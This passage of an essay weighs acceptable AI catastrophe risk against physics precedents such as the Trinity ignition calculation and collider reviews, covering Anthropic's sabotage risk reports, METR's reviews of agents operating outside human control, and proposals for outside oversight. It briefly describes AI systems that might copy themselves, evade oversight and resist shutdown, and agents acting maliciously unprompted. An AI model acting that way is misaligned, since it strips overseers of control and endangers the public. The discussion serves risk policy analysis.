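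Laws have mostly set numerical thresholds for the size of a disaster but not for its probability. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no limit on their probability. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers set their own criteria for accepting a risk. By contrast, the British radiation rules that Kent used set a maximum annual probability.

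Governments can also intervene without stating a limit on acceptable risk. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds.

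### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

AI has no numerical limit on catastrophe risk, and its closest equivalent to the collider safety reviews is a series of reports that Anthropic has written about its own models. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* whether the company's models might act on harmful aims of their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" but did not give a probability.

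Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers. That verdict is consistent with the estimate of more than 10% that he gave eleven months later, because the report covered models in use in the summer of 2025 and his estimate covers anything that anyone might build in the next ten years. But the two are easy to confuse, and a company can truthfully describe each of its current models as safe while its staff expect a serious chance of disaster from later ones.

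Anthropic also gave drafts of the pilot report to METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared the same day as the report. In March 2026 METR published a review of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would operate outside human control.

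Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, covered three dangers, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence might still support the old rating. Neither term has a number, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessed risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

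## Whether the physics cases set a standard for AI development

Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" raise the question of how low the risk would have to be. One answer borrows from 1945. If Compton was right that three in a million was about the most a world war could justify, a risk of several per cent in peacetime looks indefensible. This is an argument from consistency:

1. A three-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity is about the most that anyone could justify, even in a world war.
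2. Nothing about building AI in peacetime justifies a much higher risk.
3. Building AI carries a risk of several per cent.
4. So nobody should go on building it on the present terms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The AI risk estimates could be far too high and still exceed Compton's limit. The AI researchers' median of 5% is about 17,000 times that limit, and expected deaths rise from 24,000 at the limit to as many as 400 million at 5%. The median superforecaster's figure for extinction alone, 0.38%, is nearly 1,300 times the limit.

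### Who makes the comparison

Stuart Russell's argument has the same form but starts from nuclear reactors instead of Trinity. Max Tegmark invited the comparison by naming his constant after Compton. The comparison came up again in July 2026 in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary.

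*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories, includes 70 public comments. In one, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, worried more about an arms race with China than about competition between American companies. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" but ran the test anyway, and feared that countries racing to build AI would take similar risks.

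Zhao's account is not quite accurate. The worry was about nitrogen, not oxygen, and by July 1945 most of the physicists involved thought ignition impossible. Trinity is therefore a poor example of people knowingly risking the world, though it better illustrates how a few people can judge such a danger in secret.

Toby Ord, who led the 2008 paper on argument error, makes that second criticism in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). His discussion of ignition leaves out the three-in-a-million figure and concentrates on how the physicists checked the danger. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so their calculation got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper does. They also wanted their country to have the bomb, which could have biased them. Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that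 the checking was thorough enough.

He thinks the chance of a major error in such a calculation should have been below 1%, and cites the underestimated yield of Castle Bravo as a reason to doubt that it was. He argues that even in wartime the project could have set up a red team, like the one Calogero proposed for colliders, and a second group of physicists to work through the problem independently.

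Ord also warns against taking the comparison with AI too far. AI is not a weapon, companies rather than governments may build it, and the world was not close to total war when he wrote. He suggests reading the history of the bomb as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

### If Compton made the number up

Bethe thought Compton had invented the figure on the spot. If so, it was not a considered judgement, but the argument can use another limit. Even the most lenient annual limit from the collider debates, one in 10 million, adds up to only one in 100,000 over a century, and 5% is 5,000 times that. Someone who rejects Compton's number still has to say what risk would be acceptable, and it is hard to find anyone who has defended 5% as a limit.

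The bigger problem with using Compton's three in a million as a standard is that nobody in the physics cases knowingly ran that risk. The people in charge went ahead because they believed the danger was zero or close to it. That precedent is stricter than Compton's number. Compton recalled in his memoir requiring a firm conclusion that the bomb was safe, and the collider laboratories claimed to have reached one about their machines. AI company leaders do not claim to have reached such a conclusion about AI.

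### If the AI figures are only guesses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the third premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can work from past cases, a theory of how the event would happen, or personal judgement. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no established theory, so only judgement is left. Physicists assessing atmospheric ignition could calculate how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for an AI system that escapes control.

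This is a good reason not to treat the ratio of 17,000 as a measurement, but it doesn't make the risk small. If nobody can put a bound on the risk, nobody has shown that it is below three in a million. Kent's rule for the RHIC bounds was to assume the worst case consistent with the evidence, and for AI the evidence is consistent with a large risk.

This reply would not forbid everything, because AI, unlike dropping a pencil, could plausibly cause a disaster. A system might copy itself, evade oversight and resist shutdown. Axios notes that some AI agents have already acted maliciously without instructions. Today's systems cannot take control from humanity, but the worry is about later ones.

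The ignition calculation covered one named reaction, but AI may also create dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would rapidly discover cheap and simple ways to cause mass destruction. These methods would be dangerous even if the AI did what its users wanted, because some users would be malicious. A safety argument about one model's behaviour would not cover this danger.

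### If the benefits are large enough

Particle physics offered little that could justify a risk to everyone, whereas AI might cure diseases and make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considered AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, he found it worth running for 40 years, despite a total extinction risk of one in three. Under more cautious assumptions, the acceptable total risk fell to a few per cent.

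Jones's lower results are close to the researchers' 5%, so this objection is more serious than the doubts about Compton. But it compares AI with no AI, and developers could also build AI more slowly. Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.75% chance of losing 8 billion people. The delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from 5% to 4%.

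By the same calculation, a seven-year delay would result in more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the whole 5% risk. In practice, AI would save far fewer lives in its first years than the calculation assumes, so a delay would result in fewer deaths, and anyone who counts future generations should be willing to wait much longer. Large benefits can therefore justify a higher limit than Compton's, but they don't justify running a risk that a short delay would remove.

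### If rivals will build it anyway

Compton and Oppenheimer carried on in 1942 because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. AI companies now say much the same about China and one another. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone.

Suppose a careless company would create a 6% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one could reduce it to 5% by staying ahead. The careful company would prevent 80 million expected deaths by building AI, even though the remaining risk is far above any limit in the physics cases. A limit that binds only one developer could therefore increase the risk.

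Every company can make this argument, however, and the resulting race may be more dangerous than any of them intended. People can also be wrong about their rivals. According to Speer, Germany had dropped its bomb project almost three years before Trinity, but the Americans did not know it.

Building a technology first also gives no protection against some of its dangers. If a bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, an American test would have killed everyone just as a German one would have, so the sensible response would have been to warn the Germans. An AI that escapes control would likewise threaten the country that built it as well as others, which gives rivals a reason to agree on limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

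### If there is no single moment of ignition

Trinity was a single test, but AI companies make a long series of decisions to train, use and release models. The 5% figure covers all of those decisions together, so it is a poor guide to the risk from the next model alone.

Suppose 100 new models contribute equally to the 5%. Each adds about 0.05%, which is about 170 times Compton's limit. If the companies divided the same work into about 17,000 equal steps, each step would just meet the limit, but the total would still be 5%. The total risk therefore needs a limit as well as the risk from each decision. If the limit for the whole technology were three in a million, each of the 100 models could add only three in 100 million.

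Working in steps also gives developers a chance to notice trouble and stop, which the physicists at Trinity did not have. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The physicists could find out whether air could ignite but could not change the answer, whereas the danger from AI depends partly on how carefully people train, test and restrain it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

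This changes the conclusion more than it refutes it. If care can cut the risk from several per cent to almost nothing, building AI without it is even harder to defend. But somebody has to show that the care is working. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and, because America's lead over China is much shorter, probably an international agreement.

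### A limit, a duty and an outside review

The physics cases could set three different standards for AI: a numerical limit on the risk, a duty to show that a project is safe before it goes ahead, and a review by people with no stake in the project. The objections affect each standard differently.

| Objection | Numerical limit | Duty to show safety first | Review by people with no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
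| Compton may have invented his figure | Needs another basis, such as reactor standards | Unaffected, since his memoir states the duty without a number | Unaffected |
| The AI figures are guesses | Nobody can tell whether a project meets it | Still applies, but is much harder to satisfy | More important, because so much depends on judgement |
| AI offers large benefits | May have to be higher | Holds where delay is cheap compared with the risk | Unaffected |
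| Rivals may build it anyway | Works only if the main rivals accept it | Works only if the main rivals accept it | One country can require it alone, at some cost in time |
| There is no single moment of ignition | Has to cover the total as well as each step | Applies again to each new model | Has to be continuous |

The numerical limit is the weakest candidate for a standard, because nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to apply it. Stating a figure would still be useful, because a company or government would have to say what it means by an acceptable risk, and outsiders could then compare that figure with the risk estimates of the organization's own staff.

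The duty to show safety first has support inside the AI industry. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), OpenAI's leaders say that companies should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems. Jason Matheny drew the same lesson from the Trinity test in a comment for CSET, calling for careful risk assessments "beforehand rather than after the fact".

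In practice, the duty could stop work on the most advanced models. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it "will keep behaving well when it matters". AI developers have no evidence comparable to the old white dwarfs that the LHC reviewers could point to, which would not have survived if the danger were real. A workable version of the duty would have to accept something weaker, such as several independent safeguards that would all have to fail before a catastrophe could happen, and somebody would have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

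Outside review is the most robust of the three because it requires neither a reliable probability nor proof of safety. But it only helps if reviewers can get the information they need and someone can act on their findings.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei published his essay on 30 November 2026, as a sequel to one from September. It opposes a general pause but proposes a law for the leading AI companies, and much of it concerns outside review. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the main points:

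- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a leading model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or training inside a company, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable".
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
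- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

On paper, this proposal offers far more independence than the collider reviews did. Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC reviewers, four of the five members of the LHC group worked at CERN, and neither group could have stopped a collider. The proposal also goes further than METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which carry no legal force. But it leaves the government to decide what "unacceptable" means. Without a figure or some other test agreed in advance, officials could judge each model as loosely as the first RHIC report judged a one in 10,000 bound.

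The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. During that time, it will not use a new model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but can still use it for safety and security work, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to at least January and moved more than 100 people to safety and security work. Parekh reports that the company calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

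A waiting period improves safety only if somebody uses the time to look for problems and has the power to act on them. Giddings and Mangano took nine months to work out whether stable black holes could be dangerous, and they were working from well-understood physics. Two weeks is enough to run a set of prepared tests, but probably not to investigate a surprising result.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He compares the AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 when it ought to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of models may follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks. Even the proposed legal minimum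 would add only 12 to 18 months, far short of the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

Other critics ask why an AI company should help design the rules at all. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who he said are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also objected that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The November essay partly answers the first objection by proposing that the government be able to block models, but until Congress passes such a law, outside evaluators depend on the companies' cooperation.

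David Sacks, a White House adviser, makes the opposite complaint. He calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to its own advantage. Rules that suit Anthropic could burden its competitors. That is a reason for somebody else to write the rules, but it doesn't justify letting the companies keep judging their own models. A legislature could also set the acceptable level of risk before it reads the companies' assessments, as Kent wanted for colliders.
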